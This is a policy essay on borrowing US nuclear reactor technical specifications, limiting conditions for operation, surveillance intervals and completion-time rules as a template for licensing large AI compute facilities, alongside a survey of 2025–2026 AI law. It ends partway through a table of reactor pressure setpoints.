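# Reactor technical specifications and limiting conditions for operation as a template for compute license limits

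## What reactor technical specifications are and why they might suit compute licenses

Technical specifications are the part of a US nuclear reactor's operating license that sets binding rules for running the plant. They limit quantities such as pressure and temperature, list the equipment that must be in working order, and specify what the operator must do, and by when, if any of that equipment is out of service. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, includes them in every power reactor license.

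No known government license imposes comparable conditions on the large computing facilities where companies train AI models. Researchers have proposed licenses for the largest training jobs but have mostly not drafted the conditions. Reactor technical specifications are a worked example of such conditions and have been in use for more than fifty years. A compute license, meaning a hypothetical government permission to operate a large AI computing facility, might be able to borrow their form.

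### The categories in the federal rule

The governing rule is section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, titled *Technical specifications*. An applicant for an operating license proposes the specifications, which must be based on the plant's safety analysis, a study of possible accidents there. The applicant also submits a summary of the reasons for them, called the bases, which is not part of the specifications. The NRC may add other specifications. The specifications become part of the license when the NRC issues it, so an operator who departs from them violates the license.

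Safety limits are bounds on important process variables that protect the physical barriers that guard against an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down, notify the NRC, establish the cause, and wait for the NRC's authorization before restarting. Limiting safety system settings are the values at which automatic protective devices act. The applicant must choose them so that the automatic action corrects the problem before the plant reaches a safety limit.

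A limiting condition for operation (LCO) is the lowest functional capability or performance level of equipment required for safe operation. When a plant does not meet an LCO, the operator must shut the reactor down or take remedial action that the specifications permit, usually within a set time. Much of the daily work of compliance involves LCOs, because pumps and instruments fail far more often than reactors approach their safety limits.

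Surveillance requirements are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show the plant is meeting its limiting conditions for operation. Design features cover construction materials and physical layout that are not covered by another category and would significantly affect safety if changed. Administrative controls cover organization, procedures, recordkeeping, audit and reporting.

The same section also covers fuel reprocessing plants, which recover usable material from spent fuel. An operator who fails to meet an LCO for one process step shuts down that part of the operation and may keep the rest running. Even after the plant exceeds a safety limit, the operator need not shut down if doing so would further reduce the margin of safety. A data center may resemble a reprocessing plant more than a reactor in that it runs many separate jobs at once.

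### From the 1968 rule to the present text

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, published the rule in December 1968. It did not change the specifications in licenses issued before January 16, 1969. For any license that had none, the entire safety analysis report would count as the technical specifications. A safety analysis report is a long engineering study, and this fallback suggests that the specifications are meant to pick out the statements in it that an operator can follow and an inspector can check.

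During the 1970s the NRC began to standardize the wording of technical specifications. Its *Standardized Technical Specifications for Westinghouse PWRs* (1978) is a template for Westinghouse's pressurized water reactors, a common US design. Each LCO is at the top of a page, with its surveillance requirements directly below, and alternative sections cover four types of containment building. Where a value depends on the individual plant's design, the template has a blank or an illustrative number in parentheses. The applicant fills in the real value, which must agree with the plant's own safety analysis. NRC staff review the marked-up document and meet the applicant to settle differences. The NRC then issues the finished text as Appendix A of the operating license, and the plant is bound by that appendix rather than by the template.

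A policy statement of July 1993 set out criteria for deciding which items need an LCO, and in July 1995 the NRC wrote four such criteria into section 50.36. Plants with licenses older than August 18, 1995 did not have to propose changes to match. The current template for Westinghouse plants, Revision 5 of the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021), is likewise guidance rather than law, and the NRC only "encouraged" licensees to upgrade to it. The revisions came out of operating experience and public technical meetings between NRC staff, plant operators and the owners' groups for each reactor type. A first compute license would lack this shared experience.

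Reactors licensed under the newer Part 53 follow a counterpart rule, section 53.710, *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components*. Their technical specifications must include operating limits for the facility and limits on the inventory of radioactive material in the reactor and supporting systems. They must also define LCOs and surveillance requirements for each piece of safety-related equipment, and they keep the categories for design and administration. Equipment that matters to safety but is not classed as "safety-related" gets a lighter treatment outside the specifications. The licensee must name who may change its configuration and make sure every affected part of the organization approves.

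Section 50.36 ties safety limits to particular physical barriers, while the newer Section 53.710 ties operating limits to whether the plant can still perform its required safety functions. An AI facility has no fuel cladding or pressure vessel, so the functional wording looks easier to borrow, provided somebody can identify the facility's safety functions.

### Compute, and three kinds of rule

The AI models discussed here are programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training run is the computing job that sets the weights by processing data. Developers do large training runs on accelerators, which are chips that perform many arithmetic operations in parallel. Data centers house the accelerators and their power, cooling and network equipment.

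The unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a rate. Suppose a data center devotes 100,000 accelerators to one training run and each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Together they deliver 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so the run reaches 10²⁶ FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Half as many chips would take 58 days. The total and the rate are easy to confuse. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, spells out FLOPs as operations "per second" while describing legal thresholds that count a total.

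Lawmakers can use a number like 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold or as a ceiling. A developer who trains a model above a threshold must report, publish or test something, but may carry on training. A ceiling prohibits anyone from training a model above it. Rules can also set conditions, which need not involve numbers. A condition must hold for as long as the facility operates (for example, the system that logs training jobs must be working), and the rules prescribe a response for when it stops holding. Reactor technical specifications consist largely of ceilings and conditions.

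AI law so far consists largely of thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tiered access to AI capabilities, gives the two best-known figures. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, but California's frontier-AI law and a 2025 federal bill use the same figure. California's law applies to developers who train models above 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Master of Something's *The AI Regulation Map*. The federal bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but only a joint resolution of Congress could bring it into effect, according to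 Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Ceilings appear mainly in technical proposals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a license that is a cryptographic key unlocking a set number of operations on a chip. When the chip has used them up, the license expires, and the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains a new one. This limit on each chip does not by itself cap a model's training compute, because a developer can spread a training run over many chips and keys. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) is closer to ordinary licensing. A secure device would require a license before a very large training run, and the authority would grant it to developers who had passed some form of audit. The license would be time-limited, so the authority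 could revoke it by declining to renew it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates compute licensing as deployable now where it works through regulatory reporting, and as needing research and development where the hardware enforces it. A first compute license would therefore have to rely on records and inspection, as reactor licenses do.

Conditions are the rarest of the three in AI proposals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* comes closest. It cites a framework called SAIOP, which holds that a capability threshold alone will not stop an AI system from "running rogue" and that developers also need a "safe operating limit" with five dimensions (capability, behavior, society, governance and ethics). The phrase could come from a reactor manual, but the five dimensions do not resemble a reactor's limits, which apply to things that an instrument can read or a test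 can settle, because no instrument exists for measuring something like ethics.

### The law in December 2026

Three US states have enacted laws on frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state law aimed specifically at these models (Tran, *Governing Frontier AI*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act followed that December and Illinois's SB 315 in 2026. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois also requires independent audits, which California and New York do not (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

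Under these state laws, a developer writes a safety framework that sets out the risks of its models and the measures it takes against them. A reactor applicant also writes the first draft of its technical specifications, but the NRC then reviews the draft, settles the numbers and makes the result part of the license the plant needs to operate. The state laws require the developer to publish its framework, but no license depends on what it contains.

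An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, went further. It placed duties on compute providers as well as developers and required the ability to shut a model down completely. CSIS found that the shutdown provision was among the bill's most controversial and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contthe provision. Its absence matters for the reactor template because shutdown is the template's standard response when nothing else in the specifications applies.

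The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. An analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy forum, argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute authorizing it. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*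 (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing.

Some observers say that later events created a license all the same. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank critical of the administration, describes these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On June 26 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On July 8 the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The center argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step creates one. A post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, *What Should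 Be Done* (2026), similarly calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

The episode is good evidence that the government can hold back a release, but weaker evidence of a license, if a license means stated conditions that an applicant can read and meet. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August, but the framework was still secret in mid-October, as Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. Axios described the wider pattern in its *AI+ Government* newsletter as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Technical specifications are nearly the opposite, because an operator knows beforehand which action each failure requires.

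Congress has several AI bills before it, with different targets. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Another bill would give the government mandatory access to frontier models, which it defines by capability instead of compute, but would not make release depend on the completion of testing, according to the law firm King & Spalding in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The *Frontier Act* (2026), a House bill, uses the word "licensed", but for the independent organizations that would assess developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Representative Ocasio-Cortez, would halt construction of new AI data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards, but would not restrict the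 operation of existing ones. The halt would apply to data centers above 20 megawatts, according to Oladimeji (2026) in *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders unveil AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

### Licensing a release and licensing a facility

Nearly all of this argument concerns the release of models, which the government approves or refuses once for each model. Operating a facility is a continuing activity, the kind that limiting conditions for operation (LCOs) and surveillance requirements exist to govern. Models also don't correspond one to one with facilities, since a single data center can train models for several companies, and one company can spread a training run across several data centers.

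A release license also takes effect late. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most advanced systems will be used first, and possibly only, inside the companies that develop them. A release license would not cover a model that its developer keeps in house, but a facility license could cover it while it was still in training.

The disclaimer in Executive Order 14409 leaves limited room for a compute license, even though it does not mention facilities. It covers the "development" of models, and a ceiling on training compute restricts development whether the license applies to the model or the building. A condition that the facility's security systems be in working order is further from what the disclaimer covers. In either case, the disclaimer only limits how agencies may read one section of the order. Congress could create a compute license by statute,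 and probably only Congress could, as Just Security's argument implies.

The most serious general objection to detailed operating rules is that AI develops too quickly for them to keep up. AEI argues that regulators should therefore begin with mandated transparency. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) records a similar complaint that SB 1047, without a way to update its threshold, risked catching routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training. The reactor system partly answers this objection. Its rule fixes the categories, its templates fix the wording, and individual licenses contain the numbers, which the NRC can amend without new legislation. But reactor designs change over decades, so the reactor record offers limited evidence that an AI regulator could amend licenses quickly enough.

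### Who has compared AI with nuclear regulation

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorts them into four areas: the early governance of new technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Much of this literature focuses on nuclear weapons, treaties and inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a typical comparison between AI training and uranium enrichment, because each depends on an input that is hard to produce and possible to control. It also notes that data centers and nuclear power plants are both large enough to detect and monitor, which is more useful for a facility license.

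Domestic safety regulation, which includes power reactors, is a relatively new category in Hatz's review. Authors in this category examine the structure and powers of the NRC, nuclear liability law, and incident reporting. Some recommend "affirmative safety", under which developers must show that their activities keep certain risks below set levels. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites US nuclear regulation as an example of regulating by specific rules, but notes that the US approach has moved toward broader principles over time.

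The comparison has critics. Hatz lists the usual differences between AI and nuclear technology: AI is software and hard to monitor, private companies dominate it, it moves fast, and people disagree about its risks far more than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. Stix and colleagues reviewed rules for reactor research and development alongside those for other hazardous industries, but gave most of their attention to biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which they judged more like AI in how quickly and irreversibly harm can spread. That difference matters for technical specifications because it affects how long an operator can be given to fix a fault. A reactor operator can take days to make a repair because the safety analysis supports it, but stolen model weights cannot be recovered.

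Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful without close similarity, for instance by showing which nuclear policies would fail for AI and why. That is a reasonable standard for technical specifications too. Hatz describes no proposal based on them, and there is no known proposal elsewhere. So the comparison has to start from the reactor rules themselves, and any compute license text drafted from them illustrates what such a license could contain.

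## How a limiting condition for operation works

Every limiting condition for operation (LCO) has the same parts in the same order: a statement of what must hold, the plant states in which it must hold, a table of actions to take when it does not hold, and a list of tests. LCO 3.8.1 in the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* covers a reactor's supply of alternating-current (AC) power. It is a good example because its equipment is familiar and its action table is unusually complete.

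A reactor needs electricity for the pumps that cool its fuel, even after it shuts down. LCO 3.8.1 requires four operable power sources: two circuits from the outside grid and two diesel generators at the plant. Some plants also need automatic load sequencers, which connect equipment to a generator in stages, so the template puts those in square brackets. "Operable" means, roughly, that equipment can perform its specified safety function and that whatever it relies on, such as cooling water or lubrication, can support it.

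The LCO applies in Modes 1 to 4, the operating states from full power down to hot shutdown. In cold shutdown and refueling (Modes 5 and 6), a separate entry, LCO 3.8.2, still requires power sources, but only one grid circuit and one diesel generator. Other LCOs apply only during a specific activity. For example, LCO 3.7.15 requires at least 23 feet of water above the fuel stored in the spent fuel pool while workers are moving irradiated fuel there.

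### The action table

The action table has columns for condition, required action and completion time. A condition is one way of failing to meet the LCO. The table below gives the main entries for LCO 3.8.1, but some values are placeholders.

| Condition | What is out of service | What the operator must do | Completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One grid circuit | Check the other circuit | 1 hour, then once per 8 hours |
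| | | Restore the circuit | 72 hours |
| B | One diesel generator | Check the grid circuits | 1 hour, then once per 8 hours |
| | | Rule out a shared fault in the other generator, or start it as a test | 24 hours |
| | | Restore the generator | 72 hours |
| C | Both grid circuits | Restore one | 24 hours |
| D | One grid circuit and one diesel generator | Restore either | 12 hours |
| E | Both diesel generators | Restore one | 2 hours |
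| F | One load sequencer | Restore it | 12 hours |
| G | Any of the above, with a required action overdue | Reach Mode 3, then Mode 4 | 6 hours and 12 hours |
| H | Three or more sources | Enter LCO 3.0.3, the default shutdown rule | Immediately |

Leaving the sequencers aside, four sources that can each be in or out of service make 16 combinations, one of which meets the LCO. Conditions A and B cover two each, C and E one each, D four, and H the remaining five, so the operator has a prescribed response to every combination. A plant with an approved risk program may calculate longer repair times, up to 30 days, in place of most of those listed, but not in place of the 2 hours for losing both diesel generators.

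Suppose the senior operator on shift declares one diesel generator inoperable at 10:00 on a Tuesday. The crew must check the grid circuits by 11:00 and keep checking them. By 10:00 on Wednesday, it must either establish that the other generator does not share the fault or test that generator by starting it. If the second generator fails to start, the plant enters Condition E and the crew has 2 hours to restore one of the two. If the second generator is operable, the crew has until 10:00 on Friday to repair the first. If it misses that deadline, the plant must be in Mode 3, hot standby, by 16:00 that day and in Mode 4, hot shutdown, by 22:00.

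The table above omits an action that connects this LCO to the rest of the plant. Safety systems usually come in two redundant sets, called trains, and each diesel generator backs up one of them. If a pump in the other train breaks down while a generator is out, neither train's pump is sure to work after a loss of grid power. The operator then has 4 hours to declare the pump backed up by the broken generator inoperable too, even though the pump itself still works. Both pumps then count as out of service, and the LCO for the pumps applies.

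The plant also cannot start up in this state. A general rule, LCO 3.0.4, bars an operator from entering a mode in which an LCO applies while that LCO is unmet. One of the exceptions allows the change of mode if a risk assessment supports it, but a note above the action table makes that exception unavailable for diesel generators. A plant in cold shutdown therefore has to repair a broken generator before it heats up, even though an operating plant may run with one for 72 hours.

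Restoring equipment is only one kind of required action. If a single control rod is out of line with its group, the operator must reduce power to 75 percent or less within 2 hours and, within 5 days, re-evaluate the safety analyses to confirm that they still hold under those conditions. If the core's measured reactivity differs from the prediction by more than 1 percent, the licensee has 7 days to determine by analysis that the core is acceptable for continued operation and to set suitable restrictions. If the water level in the fuel pool is too low, workers must stop moving fuel immediately, but the reactor can keep running. "Immediately" is a defined completion time that means without delay and in a controlled manner.

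### The tests

LCO 3.8.1 has twenty surveillance requirements. Every 7 days the operator verifies that the breakers on the grid circuits are correctly aligned and that power is available. Every 31 days each diesel generator must start from standby, settle within set ranges of voltage and frequency, and then carry a load of 4,500 to 5,000 kilowatts for at least an hour. The tests done every 18 months include one that simulates a loss of grid power, in which the generator must start by itself and energize the first equipment within 10 seconds, and another that runs each generator for 24 hours.

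In the template, a surveillance is "performed" when the test is carried out, but it is "met" only while the equipment satisfies the acceptance criteria. A known failure means the surveillance is not met, even if no test is due. If an operator notices on day 10 that a generator's fuel tank is below the minimum, the operator must treat the surveillance as not met immediately rather than wait for the day-31 check. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text for the agency's courses on boiling-water reactors, tells students to pay particular attention to this distinction.

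Under SR 3.0.2, a test is on time if the operator performs it within 1.25 times the stated interval, so a 12-hour check may take place up to 15 hours after the previous one, and a 31-day test up to 38.75 days after. Using the extension does not shorten the next interval, so a plant that used all of it every time would run a 31-day test about nine times a year instead of twelve. Tests with a frequency of "once", such as once before a certain step, get no extension.

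A plant that misses even the extended date may delay declaring the LCO unmet for 24 hours or one full test interval, whichever is longer, counted from when someone discovers the omission. The delay requires a reasonable expectation that the equipment will pass, and a delay of more than 24 hours also requires a risk evaluation. A generator on a 31-day schedule could therefore go almost 70 days between tests without the plant having to declare the LCO unmet, and longer if nobody noticed the omission at first. This leeway makes sense for machinery that usually passes its tests and sits in standby between them, but it would be less suitable for a safeguard that someone might be trying to defeat.

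### Drafting conventions

The first plants had custom specifications, each with its own wording. As a result, according to the NRC manual, both the technical content and how plant staff and inspectors interpreted it varied greatly. The later templates use a restricted form of English to prevent this.

Defined terms appear in capitals wherever they occur. OPERABLE in an LCO has the meaning given in the definitions and no other, and the capitals remind the reader to look it up. The only logical connectors are AND and OR. Their position on the page is part of their meaning, because a connector joins the items at its own level of indentation, and the numbering of the actions follows the same levels. The template illustrates this with a condition that has five numbered actions, which in ordinary notation would be:

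A.1 or [A.2.1 and (A.2.2.1 or A.2.2.2)] or A.3

An operator can comply in four ways: by doing A.1 alone, A.3 alone, or A.2.1 together with either of the two actions under A.2.2. Without the indentation, the same words would read "trip or verify and reduce or perform or align", and a plant's lawyer and an inspector could each choose the reading that suited them. Required actions may use several levels of indentation, but conditions, completion times and test frequencies may use only one.

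Plants use the *Writer's Guide for Plant-Specific Improved Technical Specifications* (2010) when they draft amendments to their licenses. The guide comes from the Technical Specifications Task Force, a joint body of the reactor owners' groups, and is based on an earlier guide that the NRC and the industry developed together when they wrote the current generation of templates. The task force sent the 2010 guide to the NRC for information only.

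Much of the guide covers typography, such as margins and typefaces, but some of its formatting rules have legal uses. The footer on each page of binding text gives the number of the license amendment with which the NRC issued that page. Pages of the bases, which are not binding, have a revision number or date that the plant controls. An inspector can therefore tell from a single page whether it binds the operator and which version it is. The 2010 revision added detail on where notes may go because the templates had been inconsistent. A note can change an obligation substantially. For example, the note above the action table in LCO 3.8.1 determines whether a plant may start up with a broken generator.

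### When the clock starts

A completion time normally begins when a senior licensed operator on the shift crew determines that the LCO is not met, even if the generator has already been broken for a week. Starting at discovery is reasonable because the operator cannot act on a fault nobody has found, but it makes the start depend on the judgment of someone who works for the licensee. In October 2012, NRC staff and the industry discussed a package of twelve changes to the rules on using the specifications. The first was to clarify "time of discovery" and add an example.

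All the time limits within a condition start together. When an operator has 6 hours to reach Mode 3 and 36 hours to reach Mode 5, the second deadline is 36 hours from the start, not 42. A plant that reaches Mode 3 in 3 hours has 33 hours left to reach Mode 5.

When several conditions apply at once, each is timed separately. A plant with one grid circuit and one diesel generator out of service is in Conditions A, B and D of LCO 3.8.1, and the 12-hour limit under D usually expires first. If the crew restores the circuit after 10 hours, Conditions A and D end. Condition B continues, and its 72 hours still run from when the operator declared the generator inoperable.

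Several failures of the same kind normally share one clock. If a condition reads "one or more valves inoperable" and allows 4 hours, a second valve that fails in the third hour does not get its own 4 hours. A drafter can give each valve a separate clock by adding a note that permits separate entry for each valve. The choice matters more as the number of components grows. With two hundred valves on a single clock, a run of unrelated minor faults could force a shutdown. Separate clocks would let the plant operate indefinitely with at least one valve always out of service.

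### The default rule

LCO 3.0.3 applies in three situations: the operator has not completed the required actions for an unmet LCO, the LCO has no action for what has gone wrong, or the required action is to enter LCO 3.0.3. The operator must then take the plant to a mode or other condition in which the unmet LCO does not apply. The operator must begin within 1 hour and reach, as applicable, Mode 3 within 7 hours, Mode 4 within 13 hours and Mode 5 within 37 hours, all counted from entry into LCO 3.0.3. If a repair brings the plant back within the LCO or one of its listed conditions, the operator may stop the shutdown. Individual specifications can make exceptions. The rule applies only in Modes 1 to 4, since a plant in cold shutdown has already reached the last mode the rule requires.

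Boiling-water reactors number their modes differently, and their version sets a first deadline of about 7 hours for reaching Mode 2. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation of Technical Specifications Task Force Traveler TSTF-597, Revision 0* (2024) evaluates an industry proposal to eliminate that step.

Providing for the second situation, an LCO with no matching action, makes the specifications complete. Under the NRC-published bases for the U.S. EPR, another pressurized-water design, this situation arises when no combination of the listed conditions exactly matches the actual condition of the plant. The drafters of an LCO can therefore leave out rare or severe combinations and still know what the operator must do about them.

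Pressurized-water reactors originally had to reach hot standby within one hour, according to *Draft Traveler for NRC Feedback* (Mann, 2021), a proposal from the Technical Specifications Task Force to amend the rule. In 1980 the NRC changed this to give the crew one hour to prepare an orderly shutdown and coordinate with the grid dispatcher, who had to keep the grid stable without the plant, followed by 6 hours for the shutdown.

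Operators rarely need the rule. Mann counted 52 immediate shutdowns required by technical specifications in about 1,000 reactor-years of operation between 2010 and 2020, or roughly one per reactor every 19 years. Operators completed only about half of the shutdowns they began under LCO 3.0.3, because they often fixed the problem first.

The industry regards the single hour as too short, partly because a hurried shutdown has its own risks. Under the 2021 draft, an operator could take 24 hours instead if the entry was unplanned and the plant assessed and managed the risk. The shutdown would then follow the same schedule, so the longest permitted time to cold shutdown would rise from 37 hours to 60. At a meeting in November 2024, NRC staff and the task force were still discussing when a plant could use the longer period. One difficulty was that some plainly low-risk failures, such as the loss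 of all the instruments that detect coolant leaks, do not appear in the plants' numerical risk models, so a numerical limit on risk would exclude them from the longer period.

A Westinghouse catalogue now lists the proposal's fifth revision with the suffix "A", which normally marks a version the NRC has approved. In an email of May 12, the NRC accepted for review a Missouri plant's application to adopt the change and gave September 25, 2026 as the expected completion date (Sierra, 2026, *Callaway Plant, Unit 1*).

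### Two pumps, worked through

Dates make it easier to see how the rules about clocks interact. The template's Example 1.3-2 concerns a system with two pumps. Condition A is "one pump inoperable" and allows 7 days for the repair. Condition B applies if the 7 days run out, and requires the reactor to be in Mode 3 within 6 hours and Mode 5 within 36 hours. No condition covers two inoperable pumps. The dates below are invented.

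| Date and time | Event | Deadlines that follow |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 08:00 (day 0) | Operator declares pump 1 inoperable | Restore it by June 8, 08:00 |
| June 6, 08:00 (day 5) | Operator declares pump 2 inoperable; LCO 3.0.3 applies | Begin shutdown by 09:00; Mode 3 by 15:00; Mode 4 by 21:00; Mode 5 by June 7, 21:00 |
| June 6, 12:00 | Crew restores pump 1; LCO 3.0.3 no longer applies | Restore pump 2 by June 9, 08:00 (day 8) |
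| June 9, 08:00 | If pump 2 is still inoperable, Condition B applies | Mode 3 by 14:00; Mode 5 by June 10, 20:00 |

Condition A covers having one pump inoperable, whichever pump it is. The plant entered that condition on June 1 and never left it, and the original 7-day clock kept running while LCO 3.0.3 applied. With no further rule, the deadline for pump 2 would therefore be the original June 8, not June 13 (day 12), when a separate 7 days for pump 2 would end.

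A further rule softens this. If the second failure overlapped with the first and outlasts it, the operator may use the earlier of two deadlines. One is the original deadline plus 24 hours, and the other is the full completion time counted from the second failure. If *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the times of the two declarations and *T* is the completion time, the deadline for the second pump is

min(*t*₁ + *T* + 24 hours, *t*₂ + *T*).

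Here the two possible deadlines are June 9 and June 13, and the earlier one applies. The deadline counted from the second failure applies only when that failure comes within 24 hours of the first. If pump 2 had failed at 18:00 on June 1, its deadline would have been 18:00 on June 8, because no pump may be out of service for more than 7 days under this rule.

Small changes in the order of events can move the deadline by days. If the crew had restored pump 2 first, pump 1 would have kept its original deadline of June 8, since the extension applies only to the later failure. If pump 1 had returned to service at 07:00 on June 6, an hour before the operator declared pump 2 inoperable, the plant would have left Condition A. Pump 2 would then have had a full 7 days, until June 13, which is four days longer than it had in the original sequence. The order depends partly on the operator, who determines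 when pump 2 is inoperable.

The extension cannot be repeated. If pump 1 broke down again on June 8 and the crew repaired it within a few hours, the deadline for the other pump would still be June 9, because the extended deadline is counted from the original entry into Condition A. Two pumps that take turns failing, with overlaps, can therefore keep the plant in Condition A for at most 8 days.

### The loophole in alternating conditions

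That protection applies only within a single condition. Example 1.3-3 has two functions, X and Y. The operator has 7 days to restore an inoperable train of X (Condition A) and 72 hours to restore an inoperable train of Y (Condition B). If both are out, the operator has 72 hours to restore one of them (Condition C).

Suppose X goes out of service on day 0 and Y on day 6. The crew restores X half a day later, which ends Conditions A and C and leaves Y with a deadline of day 9. On day 8, X goes out again, which starts a new entry into Condition A with a deadline of day 15. The crew restores Y half a day later, within its 72 hours. On day 14, Y goes out again, and the cycle repeats every 8 days. No completion time ever expires, but the plant has not met the LCO at any time since day 0.

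The template states that by alternating between the conditions, "operation could continue indefinitely". It adds that this would be inconsistent with the basis of the completion times, and it requires administrative controls that limit the total time a plant may spend in any combination of conditions during one continuous failure to meet the LCO. The template does not specify the limit, which depends on the plant's own controls. LCO 3.8.1 has the same structure as the example, with a grid circuit in place of X and a diesel generator in place of Y.

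The alternation can happen unintentionally, but an operator could also do it deliberately. The binding text of the specifications sets precise time limits but has almost no rules about intent. Under the U.S. EPR bases, LCO 3.0.3 is not to be used as an "operational convenience" for routinely taking redundant equipment out of service. The NRC's *Definition of "Operational Convenience"* notes that the phrase appears only in the bases, not in the specifications. According to the paper, inspectors still often use it in their findings, in ways that do not seem to match its original meaning, and licensees lack clear guidance on which entries into an action table are improper.

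### What a compute version would have to copy

A compute license could quickly copy the three-column table, but the nuclear industry took decades to develop the rules around it, and several of those rules would have to be reworked for compute. The examples here are hypothetical.

The drafters would first need a default rule with a defined safe state, so that operators have a prescribed response to any combination of faults the tables don't cover. For a reactor, that state is a shutdown of the whole unit. A data center runs many separate jobs, so the rules for a reactor's fuel pool may be a better model. Those LCOs apply only during certain activities or while certain fuel is in storage. LCO 3.0.3 does not apply to them, and the usual action is to suspend the activity. A compute LCO could likewise apply "while a training run above a stated size is in progress" and require the operator to pause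 that run.

Somebody or something would also have to start the clock. Reactor operators hold individual licenses from the NRC, which gives them a personal reason to make an unwelcome determination promptly. Data center staff have no equivalent license. A compute license could create a similar licensed role, or it could require the clock to start automatically when a monitoring system records a fault. An automatic start would remove the discretion, but false alarms would also start the clock, and it would not work if the monitoring system itself failed.

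Large computing facilities have many thousands of components, and some are always broken. A rule about, say, logging devices would therefore be impossible to comply with if all failures shared one clock, and nearly meaningless if each had its own. One solution is to write the LCO for the function, such as a complete record of every large job, and let individual devices fail as long as the record stays complete. A compute license would also need a limit on how long an LCO can go continuously unmet, and the number should be in the license itself. Without that limit, an operator could evade a rule requiring two monitoring systems by alternating which one is "under repair."

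Compute licenses could not copy the test intervals used for reactors. The training run in the earlier example reached 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. On a reactor's 31-day schedule, with the 25 percent extension, that run could begin and end between two tests of the system meant to record it. Reactor tests tied to events are a better model. Each time operators remove the reactor's head, they must measure how fast the control rods drop before the reactor goes critical again, however recently they last measured it. A compute license could require a test of the logging system before each large run, with a "once" frequency so that no extension applies, and further tests at intervals much shorter than the run.

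## How limits are derived from a safety analysis, and whether a compute ceiling could be

Section 50.36 requires a reactor's technical specifications to be derived from its safety analysis, so an inspector should be able to trace any important limit back to a calculation. Reactor pressure is a convenient example because the derivation is short and the values are public.

### From the steel to the license

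A pressurized-water reactor keeps its cooling water liquid by holding it at very high pressure. The fuel sits in metal tubes called cladding, which keep radioactive material out of the water. If the cladding fails, the next barrier is the steel vessel and pipes that contain the water, and too much pressure could burst them.

The safety limit is based on the design pressure of that system, 2,500 pounds per square inch (psi). According to the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants Bases* (2005), engineering codes allow the vessel to reach 110 percent of design pressure during an upset, and the piping 120 percent. The safety limit is the lower of the two, 2,750 psi, which is 2,735 psi on a gauge that reads zero at atmospheric pressure (psig). Before loading fuel, the plant must pass a test in which the system is filled with water at 125 percent of design pressure.

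Analysts then work out whether any foreseeable event could push the pressure that high. They size the safety valves for a complete loss of load, in which the turbine suddenly stops taking steam and so stops removing the reactor's heat. They assume that losing the turbine does not itself shut the reactor down. They also don't count on six control systems that would normally help, including the sprays and relief valves on the pressurizer, the tank that regulates pressure. They do assume that the safety valves on the steam side work and that the supply of feedwater is normal.

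The table shows what happens as pressure moves away from normal. The safety limit comes from the NRC's template, and the other values come from the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text. A trip is an automatic reactor shutdown.

| Pressure (psig) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1,865 | Low-pressure trip |
| 2,235 | Normal operation |
| 2,260 | Sprays start to condense steam in the pressurizer |
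| 2,335 | Relief valves open |
| 2,385 | High-pressure trip |
| Higher still | Three spring-loaded safety valves open |
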